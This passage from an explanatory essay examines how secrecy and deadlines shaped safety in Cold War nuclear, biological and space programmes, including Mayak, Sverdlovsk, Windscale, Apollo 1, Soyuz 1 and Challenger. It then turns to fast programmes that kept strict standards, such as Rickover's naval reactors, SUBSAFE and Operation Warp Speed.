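The Soviet Union began extracting plutonium at a plant in the southern Urals, later called Mayak, at the end of 1948. The plant didn't have enough tanks for its liquid waste, so from 1949 to 1956 its managers poured much of it into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from. Almost all the radioactivity went in during 1950 and 1951. About 28,000 people lived along the banks. Russian researchers later estimated that people in Metlino, the nearest village, received an average dose of about 1.4 sieverts, nearly 600 times what people typically receive from natural sources in a year. One sievert raises a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer by about five percentage points.

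The managers knew what they were putting in the river, and they learned from a survey in 1951 how badly they had contaminated it. The authorities then dug wells, sent doctors to examine the villagers and banned people from using the river. But they didn't explain the ban, and many villagers ignored it. The government eventually moved about 7,500 people away, but it didn't empty Metlino until 1956. Secrecy kept the villagers from understanding the danger, and the officials who did understand it acted slowly, with no outside pressure to hurry.

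Workers inside Mayak had much the same problem as those at Oak Ridge. In March 1953 two operators accidentally started a chain reaction while moving plutonium solution between vessels. Nobody had trained them to recognise one, so they thought the bubbling gas came from an ordinary chemical reaction and told no one. Two days later one of them fell severely ill, and he eventually lost both legs.

On September 29, 1957, the cooling failed in a tank holding 70 to 80 tonnes of highly radioactive waste. The waste dried out and exploded, and a radioactive cloud spread about 300 kilometres to the north-east. The tank's poor design and unreliable instruments are enough to explain the accident, and there is little evidence that secrecy caused it. The damage from secrecy came afterwards. A local newspaper said the glow in the sky was the northern lights. The authorities took a week or more to move about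 1,100 people out of the three worst-hit villages, where the average dose was around half a sievert. They moved another 9,000 or so over the next two years, many of whom kept eating local food in the meantime.

The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had known about an accident for well over a decade but had said nothing in public. Critics suspected it wanted to protect America's nuclear industry, though it may have been protecting its sources. The Soviet government confirmed the explosion in 1989.

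### Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a secret military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so it couldn't admit what the laboratory was making.

Ken Alibek, who later helped to run the Soviet biological weapons programme, heard about the cause of the accident from colleagues. In his account, a technician removed a clogged filter and left a note about it, but the supervisor didn't record the removal in the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. If Alibek is right, the accident began with a reporting mistake that could have happened in any factory.

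The city's doctors didn't know about the release and thought the first patients had pneumonia. They learned it was anthrax on April 10, when the pathologist Faina Abramova examined one of the bodies. Some victims fell ill as late as six weeks after the release. Antibiotics usually prevent the disease if people take them before symptoms appear, so a warning on the first day could have saved many lives.

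Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. Abramova and a colleague, Lev Grinberg, hid their notes and tissue samples, which showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Some foreign experts still believed the meat story. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found it plausible in the 1980s after talking to Soviet doctors.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the military had been responsible. He had been the Communist Party's chief in the region in 1979. Also in 1992, Meselson took a team to the city to interview victims' families and map where each person had been on April 2. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994, 15 years after the release.

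### The case for secrecy

Secrecy can keep dangerous knowledge from people who would use it to do much more harm than any industrial accident. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology* recounts that in 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller feared that Germany would build a nuclear weapon. Szilard persuaded colleagues to stop publishing some of their results, including a 1940 measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had turned away from graphite after a faulty measurement of their own, and they didn't see the correct one. Historians disagree about how much withholding it mattered, because at least one German physicist worked out that impurities had spoiled the German measurement, and the army may have rejected pure graphite as too expensive.

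Secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, worked at Los Alamos, where compartmentalisation was weakest, and gave Soviet intelligence detailed information about the bomb. The same project had kept basic facts about uranium from its own workers at Oak Ridge.

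A secret programme also protects its staff from outside pressure. Groves could gamble on K-25, and Los Alamos could give up on the plutonium gun, without defending either decision in public. This can help safety if managers find it easier to admit mistakes that newspapers won't report. American aviation gets some of this benefit with very little secrecy. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of errors from pilots and air traffic controllers, removed their names and published the lessons.

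The advisory committee on radiation experiments accepted that, in an intense national crisis, a government should withhold information whose release could endanger its efforts. But it warned that officials can use fear of embarrassment or lawsuits as a reason to hide the matters that most affect the public. It also found that the government had kept secret some of its rules for classifying information, so outsiders couldn't check whether officials were following them.

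In most of these cases, officials could have warned people without revealing how to make a weapon. Doctors in Sverdlovsk needed to know that people had breathed in anthrax, but not how the army had prepared the spores. Families on the Techa River needed to know that the water was radioactive. Oak Ridge was harder because a useful explanation had to include facts about neutrons that would also have helped a bomb designer. Even there, the colonel could explain the danger to a small group of engineers without revealing those facts to Germany.

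### Secrecy and unaccountable government

The Soviet Union was both secretive and unaccountable, so the Soviet cases alone can't show whether secrecy or lack of accountability did more harm. The United States kept many of the same secrets but had elections, independent courts and a free press. The table shows how long the public waited for a reliable account of each event.

| Event | Country | How the facts came out | Delay |
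|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections, 1945–47 | United States | Congressional report, then a reporter | About 40 years |
| Deliberate release of radioactive iodine at Hanford, 1949 | United States | Government documents released after public pressure | 37 years |
| Waste in the Techa, 1949–56 | Soviet Union | Official disclosures as the Soviet system opened up | About 40 years |
| Mayak tank explosion, 1957 | Soviet Union | An exile's article, then official confirmation | 19 years for the article, 32 for confirmation |
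| Y-12 chain reaction, 1958 | United States | Unclassified report | 7 weeks |
| Nerve gas at Dugway, Utah, 1968 | United States | Pentagon document released by a senator's office | About a week |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax, 1979 | Soviet Union | A president's admission, then a scientific study | 13 years for the admission |

Americans waited about as long as Soviet citizens for some of these facts. Officials at Hanford deliberately released the iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants, and they didn't warn the people living downwind. A democratic government can evidently keep a harmful secret for decades, because voters and judges can't respond to what they don't know about.

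But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because two equally secret plants making the same material did very different amounts of physical harm. Hanford also put radioactive material into a river, the Columbia, and a later study estimated that someone who ate a lot of its fish would have received roughly 15 millisieverts over nearly 50 years, about a hundredth of the average dose at Metlino. This comparison slightly understates the harm from Hanford, because its airborne iodine gave some local children much larger doses to the thyroid gland. The Columbia is much larger than the Techa, and Hanford had stored its most dangerous liquid waste in tanks from the start, although some later leaked. The Soviet Union was also much poorer, and its officials had less to fear from the people they harmed.

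Accountability improved safety most when some information got out. After the accidental chain reaction at Y-12, Union Carbide Nuclear Company's *Accidental Radiation Excursion at the Y-12 Plant* (1958) went to the usual recipients of unclassified nuclear reports, so engineers at other plants could learn from it. A similar accident at Mayak had killed three people in January 1958, and the Soviet government kept it secret for decades. American laboratories later developed shared safety standards, and the United States has had no accidental chain reaction of this kind since 1978, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Libby Johnson*.

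The army denied responsibility when about 6,000 sheep fell ill or died near its Dugway testing ground. Then a senator's office released a Pentagon document showing that the army had sprayed nerve gas from an aircraft the day before the first animals sickened. Congress restricted open-air tests the following year. But after Sverdlovsk, the Soviet programme kept growing for another decade because the people who knew the truth had no safe way to publish it.

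Giving a few outsiders access to secrets is a possible compromise, but it doesn't always work. From 1946 a joint committee of Congress had the right to see the Atomic Energy Commission's secrets and considerable power over the commission's work. Its members became some of the nuclear programme's strongest supporters. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, partly because critics thought it had grown too close to the industry.

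## What deadlines did to safety

Secrecy can stop people from reporting a hazard, and a deadline can lead managers to carry on even after someone has reported it, because they don't think they have time to deal with it. Every crash programme has some kind of deadline, either a date a leader has announced or the unknown day when a rival might get there first.

### How a fixed date wears down safety

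Engineers do much of their testing near the end of a project, because they have to build something before they can test it. Suppose a team has two years to build and test a rocket, with the last six months set aside for tests. If construction runs four months late and the launch date doesn't move, two months remain for six months of tests. The team can shorten the tests, combine them or leave some out. Combining tests isn't always dangerous. Mueller's all-up flights of the Saturn V worked, but only after very thorough testing on the ground.

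Deadlines cut into astronauts' training in the space shuttle programme of the 1980s. The presidential commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 found that one late change to a mission's cargo could force several groups of planners to redo their work in turn. Crews trained last, in whatever time remained. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that, without the accident, somebody would soon have had to insist on delaying a launch because the crew wasn't trained.

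A deadline also encourages managers to leave known faults unfixed. Fixing a fault is certain to cause a delay, whereas ignoring it does no harm unless something goes wrong. If a fault has a 1 in 100 chance of destroying a spacecraft on each flight, a manager who ignores it has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten flights safely. By then the fault looks much less serious, although the risk on the next flight is still 1 in 100.

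The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People in an organisation gradually come to accept departures from their own standards as normal, because nothing has yet gone wrong. Engineers see something the design doesn't allow, study it and decide it is tolerable. They then judge the next, slightly worse problem against this new standard. Each step is small, and nobody has to break a rule. Vaughan thought that schedules and tight budgets encouraged the process, but it can happen without a deadline.

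As a deadline approaches, the burden of proof can also shift. Normally, engineers must show that a launch is safe before it goes ahead, but managers in a hurry may instead ask anyone who objects to show that it is unsafe. If the evidence is too thin to prove either, a launch that would normally be delayed then goes ahead.

### The Windscale fire

Britain made plutonium for its first atomic bombs in two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England. In 1954 the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb. Daxue Sun describes how the pressure passed from the government to the weapon designers and the staff at Windscale. The staff now had to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in reactors designed only for plutonium. They had little time, because Britain wanted to test its bomb before an international ban on nuclear tests, which looked increasingly likely.

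The staff made tritium by putting rods of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily, into the reactor. Later rods held more lithium in a thinner case. The reactors also had a problem that their designers hadn't fully understood. Neutrons knocked atoms in the graphite core out of place, which stored energy that could suddenly come out as heat. Operators released this energy from time to time by warming the core, a procedure called annealing. Before the anneal of October 1957, they had let one of the reactors run about a third longer than usual.

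On October 8 the operators thought the anneal was dying away, so they heated the core a second time. Some of the fuel caught fire, but they didn't discover this until October 10. They put the fire out with water the next day, knowing the water might cause an explosion. Radioactive iodine had escaped, so the government banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. Later estimates were that up to about 240 cancers resulted.

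Sir William Penney's committee of inquiry interviewed 37 people in nine days. It concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too quickly. Their instruments weren't positioned to measure the hottest parts of the core during an anneal, and they had no proper manual for the procedure. But Penney also ran the weapons programme that needed the tritium, so he was badly placed to ask whether its demands were too great.

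Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* says safety at Windscale sometimes came second to production targets. The demand for tritium is well documented and explains why the reactor contained flammable rods. The schedule is harder to blame for the second heating, which the committee attributed to misleading readings and poor instructions. The rushed programme also had some good safety equipment. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding filters to the chimneys during construction. Some staff called them Cockcroft's Folly, but in 1957 they caught much of the radioactive dust.

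### The Apollo 1 fire and NASA's reforms

On January 27, 1967, NASA had less than three years left to meet Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing. Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in a sealed Apollo spacecraft at Cape Kennedy. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and a lot of flammable material. A fire started, probably from a spark in the wiring. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inwards, the rising pressure held it shut. All three men died from breathing toxic gases.

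NASA's own inquiry found many signs of haste. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* (Apollo 204 was the flight's official name) reports that the manufacturer delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make. Nobody had tested a complete spacecraft for vibration. The people in charge of the rehearsal agreed orally to go ahead without completing or signing the list of problems they were supposed to settle first. NASA issued 209 pages of changes to the test procedure at 5.30 the evening before. The board concluded that these late changes left the staff too little time to learn the procedure but didn't contribute to the accident.

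The strongest evidence that the schedule mattered comes from NASA's head, James Webb. *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), by the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, quotes his testimony that the redesigned spacecraft included improvements NASA had known about before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was the removal of combustible material. But Webb was also talking about things NASA had learned since the fire, so it isn't clear how much of this material had stayed in the cabin because of the schedule.

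The committee mainly blamed overconfidence. Astronauts in the earlier Mercury and Gemini programmes had breathed pure oxygen without a fire, and NASA believed it had removed every possible source of a spark. Nobody had classed the rehearsal as hazardous, even though NASA had commissioned research on oxygen fires. Engineers had rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might open by accident in space, a reasonable concern unrelated to the deadline. A few days later, a similar fire in an Air Force test chamber in Texas killed two airmen. The Air Force was not rushing to reach the Moon, so people could clearly underestimate this danger without a deadline.

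NASA then made several changes:

- It strictly limited the amount and position of combustible material in the cabin.
- It fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, and equipment for fighting fires.
- It modified the spacecraft so that the cabin could contain air as well as pure oxygen on the launch pad.
- It classed all tests in pure oxygen as hazardous, and required emergency training for the staff and rescue equipment at the pad.
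- It created a flight safety office independent of the managers responsible for the flights.

The first crewed Apollo flight took off in October 1968, 20 months later than planned. The Senate committee reported that the programme's estimated cost had risen by $472 million, or about 2 per cent, mostly because the launches would take longer to complete. NASA still met Kennedy's deadline with five months to spare. NASA was lucky that some of the repair work overlapped with other delays, since neither the Saturn V nor the lunar lander was ready to carry people in early 1967.

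The senators disagreed about the deadline. The full committee put safety ahead of any target date, but thought that without one the programme would keep taking more time and money. Two members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, replied that a landing in the 1970s "would in no way be a political or technical disaster". They also worried that Congress might never have learned about NASA's management problems if nobody had died. In 1965 a NASA team had severely criticised the company building the spacecraft, and the agency hadn't told the committee. NASA officials testified that those problems didn't cause the fire.

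### Soyuz 1

Three months after the Apollo fire, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov on the first crewed flight of its new Soyuz spacecraft. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini crews. Soviet leaders wanted a space success in 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution. A second Soyuz was to take off the next day with three more cosmonauts and dock with Komarov's, and two of the three would then spacewalk across to his spacecraft.

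All three attempts to test the Soyuz without a crew had gone badly. In November 1966 the first spacecraft lost control of its direction in orbit, and its self-destruct system blew it up on the way down because it was going to land in the wrong place. In December the second spacecraft's escape system fired by mistake on the launch pad and set the rocket on fire, and the explosion killed at least one person. The third spacecraft returned in February 1967 with a hole burned through its heat shield and sank through the ice of the Aral Sea. Engineers fixed the faults they had found but didn't fly another test before Komarov's launch on April 23.

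One of Komarov's solar panels failed to open, leaving him short of power, and he had trouble steering. The managers cancelled the second launch and brought him down the next day. His main parachute stuck in its container and the reserve tangled, so the capsule hit the ground at high speed and killed him. The second Soyuz had the same parachute system, so its crew might well have died too if it had launched.

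Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of the cosmonauts, recorded in his diary the political pressure for a flight that spring. Historians have questioned a more dramatic story, in which engineers listed 203 faults and Yuri Gagarin tried to take his friend Komarov's place. It comes mostly from what a former KGB officer recalled many years later. The decision to fly is damning even without that story, but the three tests hadn't revealed the parachute fault, and a fourth might have missed it too. After the accident, the Soviet Union slowed down and flew several more Soyuz spacecraft without crews before sending up another cosmonaut in October 1968.

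### Challenger

NASA had a target for the number of space shuttle flights, although the shuttle wasn't a crash programme with a single goal and a final date. NASA had promised that the shuttle would make space travel routine and cheap, and in 1985 it was planning for 24 flights a year by 1990. The nine flights it managed in 1985 had already stretched its staff to the limit, and it had scheduled 15 for 1986. On January 28, 1986, after 24 shuttle flights, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. In a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the presidential commission wrote that America's reliance on the shuttle had put "relentless pressure" on NASA to fly more often.

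The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident documented many effects of this pressure. NASA had put off buying spare parts, so technicians preparing Challenger for its last flight had to take 45 of the about 300 parts it needed from other shuttles. Some workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week. On January 6, fatigue contributed to a serious incident in which another shuttle lost liquid oxygen less than five minutes before its planned launch. NASA held its main readiness review for Challenger while that shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors found damaged seals in that shuttle's boosters only after the review.

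The failure of the same kind of seal destroyed Challenger. Each joint in the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in, and under the original design no gas was supposed to reach them. Engineers found erosion on an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight in 1981, studied it and decided it was acceptable. Over the next four years they saw erosion repeatedly, sometimes worse than before. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, at 12°C, they found that gas had leaked past the first ring in some of the joints. That summer NASA formally restricted launches because of seal damage, then waived the restriction for one flight after another. Engineers were working on a better joint, but the shuttles kept flying with the old one. Vaughan based the idea of normalisation of deviance mainly on this case.

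Two dozen safe flights are weak evidence that a spacecraft is safe. If the true risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 per flight, NASA would have had about a 38 per cent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. Feynman, the physicist who had taught workers at Oak Ridge about neutrons, sat on the commission and asked NASA staff to estimate the risk. Managers put it at about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers usually at closer to 1 in 100.

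The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until it was at least 12°C because cold rubber is stiff and slow to seal a gap. NASA's managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive, which was true, since one of the warmest flights had also had a leak. Thiokol's managers then talked privately and overruled their engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe".

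It is less clear that the schedule caused the decision that night to launch. The commission questioned under oath everyone who played a key part, and found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for a launch. It also rejected a rumour that the White House wanted the crew to appear during the president's State of the Union speech. NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch several times, which suggests it was willing to delay. In Vaughan's view, its managers were following rules they had gradually come to accept, and under those rules the seals were safe enough.

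The shuttle programme also had a real fixed date. NASA wanted to launch two space probes in May 1986 using Centaur, a booster full of volatile liquid fuel that a shuttle would carry in its cargo bay. If NASA missed the date, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. To save time, it approved safety improvements for a later military version of Centaur but not for the first two boosters. After Challenger, it set aside more than $75 million to improve those two, then cancelled the shuttle version of Centaur. One of the probes, Galileo, left in 1989 on a less dangerous booster and still reached Jupiter.

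Challenger shows that a repeated target can do some of the same damage as a single deadline. A repeated target may be worse in one respect, because each successful flight makes a known fault look safer. Managers of a crash programme with only a few flights have fewer chances to get used to a fault, although NASA carried its confidence in pure oxygen over from Gemini to Apollo.

### The deaths at Los Alamos

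The two accidental chain reactions that killed scientists at Los Alamos both happened after Japan had announced its surrender, which suggests that deadlines were not the main danger there.

On August 21, 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian went back to the laboratory after dinner to run an experiment by himself, against the safety rules, with only a guard in the room. He stacked heavy bricks around a ball of plutonium to reflect neutrons back into it and measure how close it was to a chain reaction. He was holding the last brick over the stack when his instruments showed that adding it would start a reaction. As he pulled it away, he dropped it onto the plutonium. He knocked it off almost at once, but died of radiation sickness 25 days later.

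In May 1946, Louis Slotin was demonstrating with the same ball of plutonium. He was holding the upper half of a beryllium shell slightly open with a screwdriver when the screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin flipped the upper half off, which probably saved the other people in the room, and died nine days later. The laboratory had a deadline, because it was preparing for bomb tests in the Pacific that July, but the stakes were much lower than in the war.

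Wartime urgency may still have played a part. The laboratory had adopted these quick hand methods when every week seemed to matter, and its scientists kept using them afterwards. Chance may also explain the timing. In June 1945 an accidental chain reaction in uranium at Los Alamos exposed several people to radiation but killed no one. With so few accidents, the fatal ones could easily have happened before or after the surrender.

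Other kinds of accident did kill people during the wartime project. In September 1944 two men died in an explosion at a small thermal diffusion plant in Philadelphia, where workers were learning to run the much larger plant that Groves wanted built in 90 days. The Los Alamos deaths are therefore better evidence that dangerous habits can outlast a deadline than that deadlines are harmless.

### A measured effect of racing

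Accidents are too rare and too varied to show exactly how much hurrying reduces care. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biology, a field with thousands of similar projects. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins by firing X-rays at protein crystals. They deposit their results in the public Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure for detail and fit to the data. A scientist who spends longer on the crystals and the model can usually get a better score, but a rival might publish first.

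Hill and Stein describe the choice with a formula. If a scientist spends time m on a project, the expected reward is:

reward = e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) × expected share of the credit

P is the project's potential, or how important other scientists will consider a good result. Q(m) is the quality, which rises with m. The term e^(−rm) discounts later rewards at a rate r. The first team to publish gets a larger share of the credit, so if there may be a rival, a team's expected share falls as m grows. The more likely a rival is, the earlier the best time to stop. The model predicts that the most important projects will be the most rushed, because they attract the most rivals.

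To test this, the economists used 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind in the database. They estimated each structure's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts known beforehand, such as the species the protein came from. University and company laboratories solved 16,215 of the structures. The other 4,219 came from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to solve many different proteins. These groups served as the comparison because they care much less about being first. They published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, against 83 per cent for the other laboratories.

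The comparison matters because important proteins might be harder to solve. If so, both kinds of laboratory should do worse on them, and any extra decline in the competitive laboratories probably comes from racing. The table uses Hill and Stein's estimates to compare proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

| Important proteins compared with unimportant ones | Structural genomics groups | Other laboratories | Difference due to competition |
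|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to finished structure | 1.8 months longer | 2.5 months shorter | 4.3 months shorter |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.26 lower | 0.65 lower | 0.39 lower |

Competition therefore made the work about 20 per cent faster and noticeably lower in quality. This result depends on important proteins being equally difficult for both groups. The structural genomics groups tended to work on smaller and simpler proteins, but adjusting for size hardly changed the estimates. The measure of time is less reliable than the measure of quality because it leaves out the months scientists spend growing crystals.

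A survey experiment supports the explanation. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, randomly telling some that a rival was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Those told a rival was likely expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating the main experiments, and scored 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six kinds of check. In a larger survey of 8,237 scientists, those facing a likely rival planned to finish sooner in every field and to do fewer checks in nearly all of them. Scientists may not act as they say they would in a survey, and most of those invited didn't answer.

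Other researchers eventually redid most of the poor structures, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Being able to redo a protein structure is no help in judging a programme whose mistakes could kill people before anyone corrects them.

### How much of the blame belongs to the deadline

Governments hold inquiries after accidents, but hardly ever after a hurried programme that went well. Inquiries also examine failed projects much more thoroughly than anyone examines successful ones. The Apollo 204 Review Board, for example, found faults that had nothing to do with the fire. To know whether the Apollo spacecraft's 113 unfinished changes were unusual, we would need the same count for spacecraft that flew safely. To measure how much deadlines raise the risk of an accident, researchers would need to compare hurried and unhurried programmes, whether or not they had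 accidents, and nobody has done this for large government projects.

The evidence that deadlines contributed to the four accidents varies. Soyuz 1 has the clearest link, because Soviet managers put a person on board after three bad test flights, during a political push for a success. Webb tied Apollo 1 to the schedule in his testimony, though overconfidence probably mattered at least as much. Before the Challenger accident, the flight rate left NASA's staff less time to examine warnings, but no one has shown that it decided the outcome of the meeting the night before the launch. Windscale has the weakest link, since pressure for tritium made the reactor more dangerous but doesn't explain why the operators misread it.

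Unlike the accidents, Hill and Stein's study has a comparison group, which makes it much more believable that hurrying causes people to take less care. We can't use it to estimate how many extra deaths a given deadline would cause, and the scientists it studied were racing one another rather than working to an announced date.

Accidents can delay a programme far longer than careful work would have. NASA sent no astronauts into space for 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire and for 32 months after Challenger. The Soviet Union waited 18 months after Soyuz 1, and Britain never restarted either of the Windscale reactors. But the threat of delay isn't enough to make a manager who cares only about the date behave safely. If an accident would stop the programme for 20 months and a repair would take two, the repair saves time on average only if skipping it carries more than a 10 per cent chance of an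 accident. If the risk is smaller, skipping the repair is faster on average, so someone needs the authority to insist on it for the sake of the people it protects.

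## Fast programmes that kept strict safety standards

People in a hurry don't always take less care. The US Navy sent its first nuclear submarine to sea less than five years after Congress approved it, and has never reported a reactor accident. In 2020 drug companies developed and tested Covid-19 vaccines in under a year. In 1942 physicists working on the atomic bomb took the time to check whether it might set fire to the atmosphere.

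### The first nuclear submarine

In 1946 the Navy sent five officers and three civilians under Captain Hyman Rickover to Oak Ridge to study reactors. According to the Naval Submarine League, Rickover saw the job as essentially engineering and planned research only to fill gaps in what engineers needed to know. His staff worked on reactors cooled by water, liquid sodium or gas, then dropped gas cooling in 1949.

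| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 1950 | Congress approves the first nuclear submarine, Nautilus |
| June 1952 | Shipbuilders lay its keel |
| March 1953 | A land-based copy of its reactor runs for the first time |
| June 1953 | The land-based reactor runs for long enough to have crossed the Atlantic |
| January 1954 | Nautilus is launched |
| January 17, 1955 | Nautilus sails under nuclear power |

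Like Groves, Rickover saved time by starting to build before the research was finished. Work on the hull began nine months before anyone had run that kind of reactor. But he also paid for a complete copy of the submarine's power plant in the Idaho desert, where engineers could find its faults before a crew's lives depended on it. The sodium reactor, a back-up in case water cooling failed, leaked in a second submarine, Seawolf, and the Navy soon replaced it with a water-cooled one.

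In September 1954 a small steam pipe burst while Nautilus was being tested at the dock. The shipyard had fitted the wrong kind of pipe, and nobody could tell which other pipes were wrong. Rickover had all the suspect pipe torn out of both submarines. Nautilus still sailed only about two weeks after its target date of January 1, 1955.

### Rickover's rules

Two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, Rickover (1979) explained his methods to Congress in *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*. He wanted one person to be responsible for every stage, from research to repairs, because he thought that when several people share responsibility, nobody really has it. He therefore held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Naval Submarine League, when Argonne National Laboratory wouldn't accept technical direction from his office,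 he gradually moved the laboratory's work to a new plant run by Westinghouse.

Reactor operators trained for a year before joining a ship, with six months in a classroom and six months running a real reactor on land. Rickover refused to use simulators because an instructor could undo a trainee's mistake by flicking a switch. The nuclear power school's examinations had no multiple-choice questions, and Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself.

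The captain of each nuclear ship had to write to Rickover regularly about problems with the power plant. Rickover's engineers then applied what they learned from one reactor to all the others. He also refused to trade safety for performance. Removing 100 tons of radiation shielding would have made a typical submarine 2 per cent lighter, but would have exposed the crew to ten times as much radiation.

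The obvious weakness of this arrangement was that the man in charge of delivering the reactors also decided whether they were safe. As a partial safeguard, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an advisory committee of reactor experts reviewed the ships' safety separately.

By 1979 the Navy had 127 nuclear-powered ships and more than 1,800 reactor-years of experience (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). Rickover testified that it had never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that significantly affected the environment. An accident-free record of that length is still statistically compatible with an accident risk of up to about 1 in 600 per reactor-year. The Navy has since passed 7,000 reactor-years without reporting an accident, which lowers that upper limit to about 1 in 2,300.

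Other programmes of the time show that such accidents were a real danger. In January 1961 an operator of a small US Army reactor, at the same Idaho testing station as Rickover's prototype, pulled a control rod out too far by hand, causing an explosion that killed all three men on duty. That July a cooling pipe failed on the Soviet submarine K-19, which had no back-up cooling system. Its crew improvised one, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks.

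### Thresher and SUBSAFE

Rickover controlled the reactor but not the rest of the submarine. On April 10, 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the Navy's explanation. A joint in a seawater pipe probably failed, and spray caused short circuits that shut down the reactor. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air pipes froze and blocked them.

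The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. Of those, 14 per cent were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in all, but Thresher still went to sea.

The first failure may have been electrical, as *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER* argues from underwater sound recordings. But even if no joint burst, the shipyard had strong evidence of a dangerous fault and didn't check the remaining joints.

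Less than two months later the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification scheme meant only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in. Workers must keep signed records of the materials, welds and tests that matter for either purpose. The Navy will not certify a submarine without these records, even if the work was done well.

Before sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official. An engineer responsible for technical standards and a representative of the safety office also attend. The manager, the engineer and the safety representative can each stop the process until someone resolves the problem. A second review follows the trials. The manager has a schedule to keep, but the engineer and the safety representative belong to separate parts of the organisation.

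The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has lost only one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss, but this is hard to know because a court of inquiry could not determine the cause, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Navy had put off some of Scorpion's safety work to get it back to sea sooner.

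The comparison before and after 1963 makes SUBSAFE look a little more effective than it was. The number of losses depends on whether one counts submarines that sank in shipyards or that the Navy later raised (Cox 2018, *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*). Some of the early losses were collisions. The U.S. Navy lists two in the 1920s in which surface ships rammed submarines, killing 73 people. Submarines were also getting safer before SUBSAFE. The Navy lost three between the end of the Second World War and 1963, including Thresher, or about one every six years. But even at that lower rate, the chance of losing no more than one in the next 40 years would have been about 1 per cent.

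A better sign that the scheme works came in 2005, when USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed. The collision killed one sailor and tore open the bow, but the crew managed to surface.

SUBSAFE also weakened as its good record grew longer. A review in the mid-1980s found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". It also found that staff had begun to treat requirements as goals. In 1985 the Navy set up an independent office to audit the work. The Challenger accident a few months later gave the review more urgency. The Navy now plays staff a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing during their yearly training.

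### How Operation Warp Speed bought time

On May 15, 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, the first of them by January 2021. Until then, the mumps vaccine had been the fastest to develop, taking about four years.

Developers usually test a vaccine in three phases. They give it to a few dozen volunteers to look for side effects and find a dose, then to hundreds, and finally to thousands to see whether it prevents the disease. Between phases they often spend months analysing results and raising money, and they don't build a large factory until they know the vaccine works.

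In 2020 the companies overlapped these steps. Moderna gave its first injection on March 16, began its second phase in May and started a trial of about 30,000 people on July 27, while still following the earlier volunteers. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech combined all the phases in a single trial. The government paid for doses and factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. It would lose money on a vaccine that failed, but no patient would receive that vaccine.

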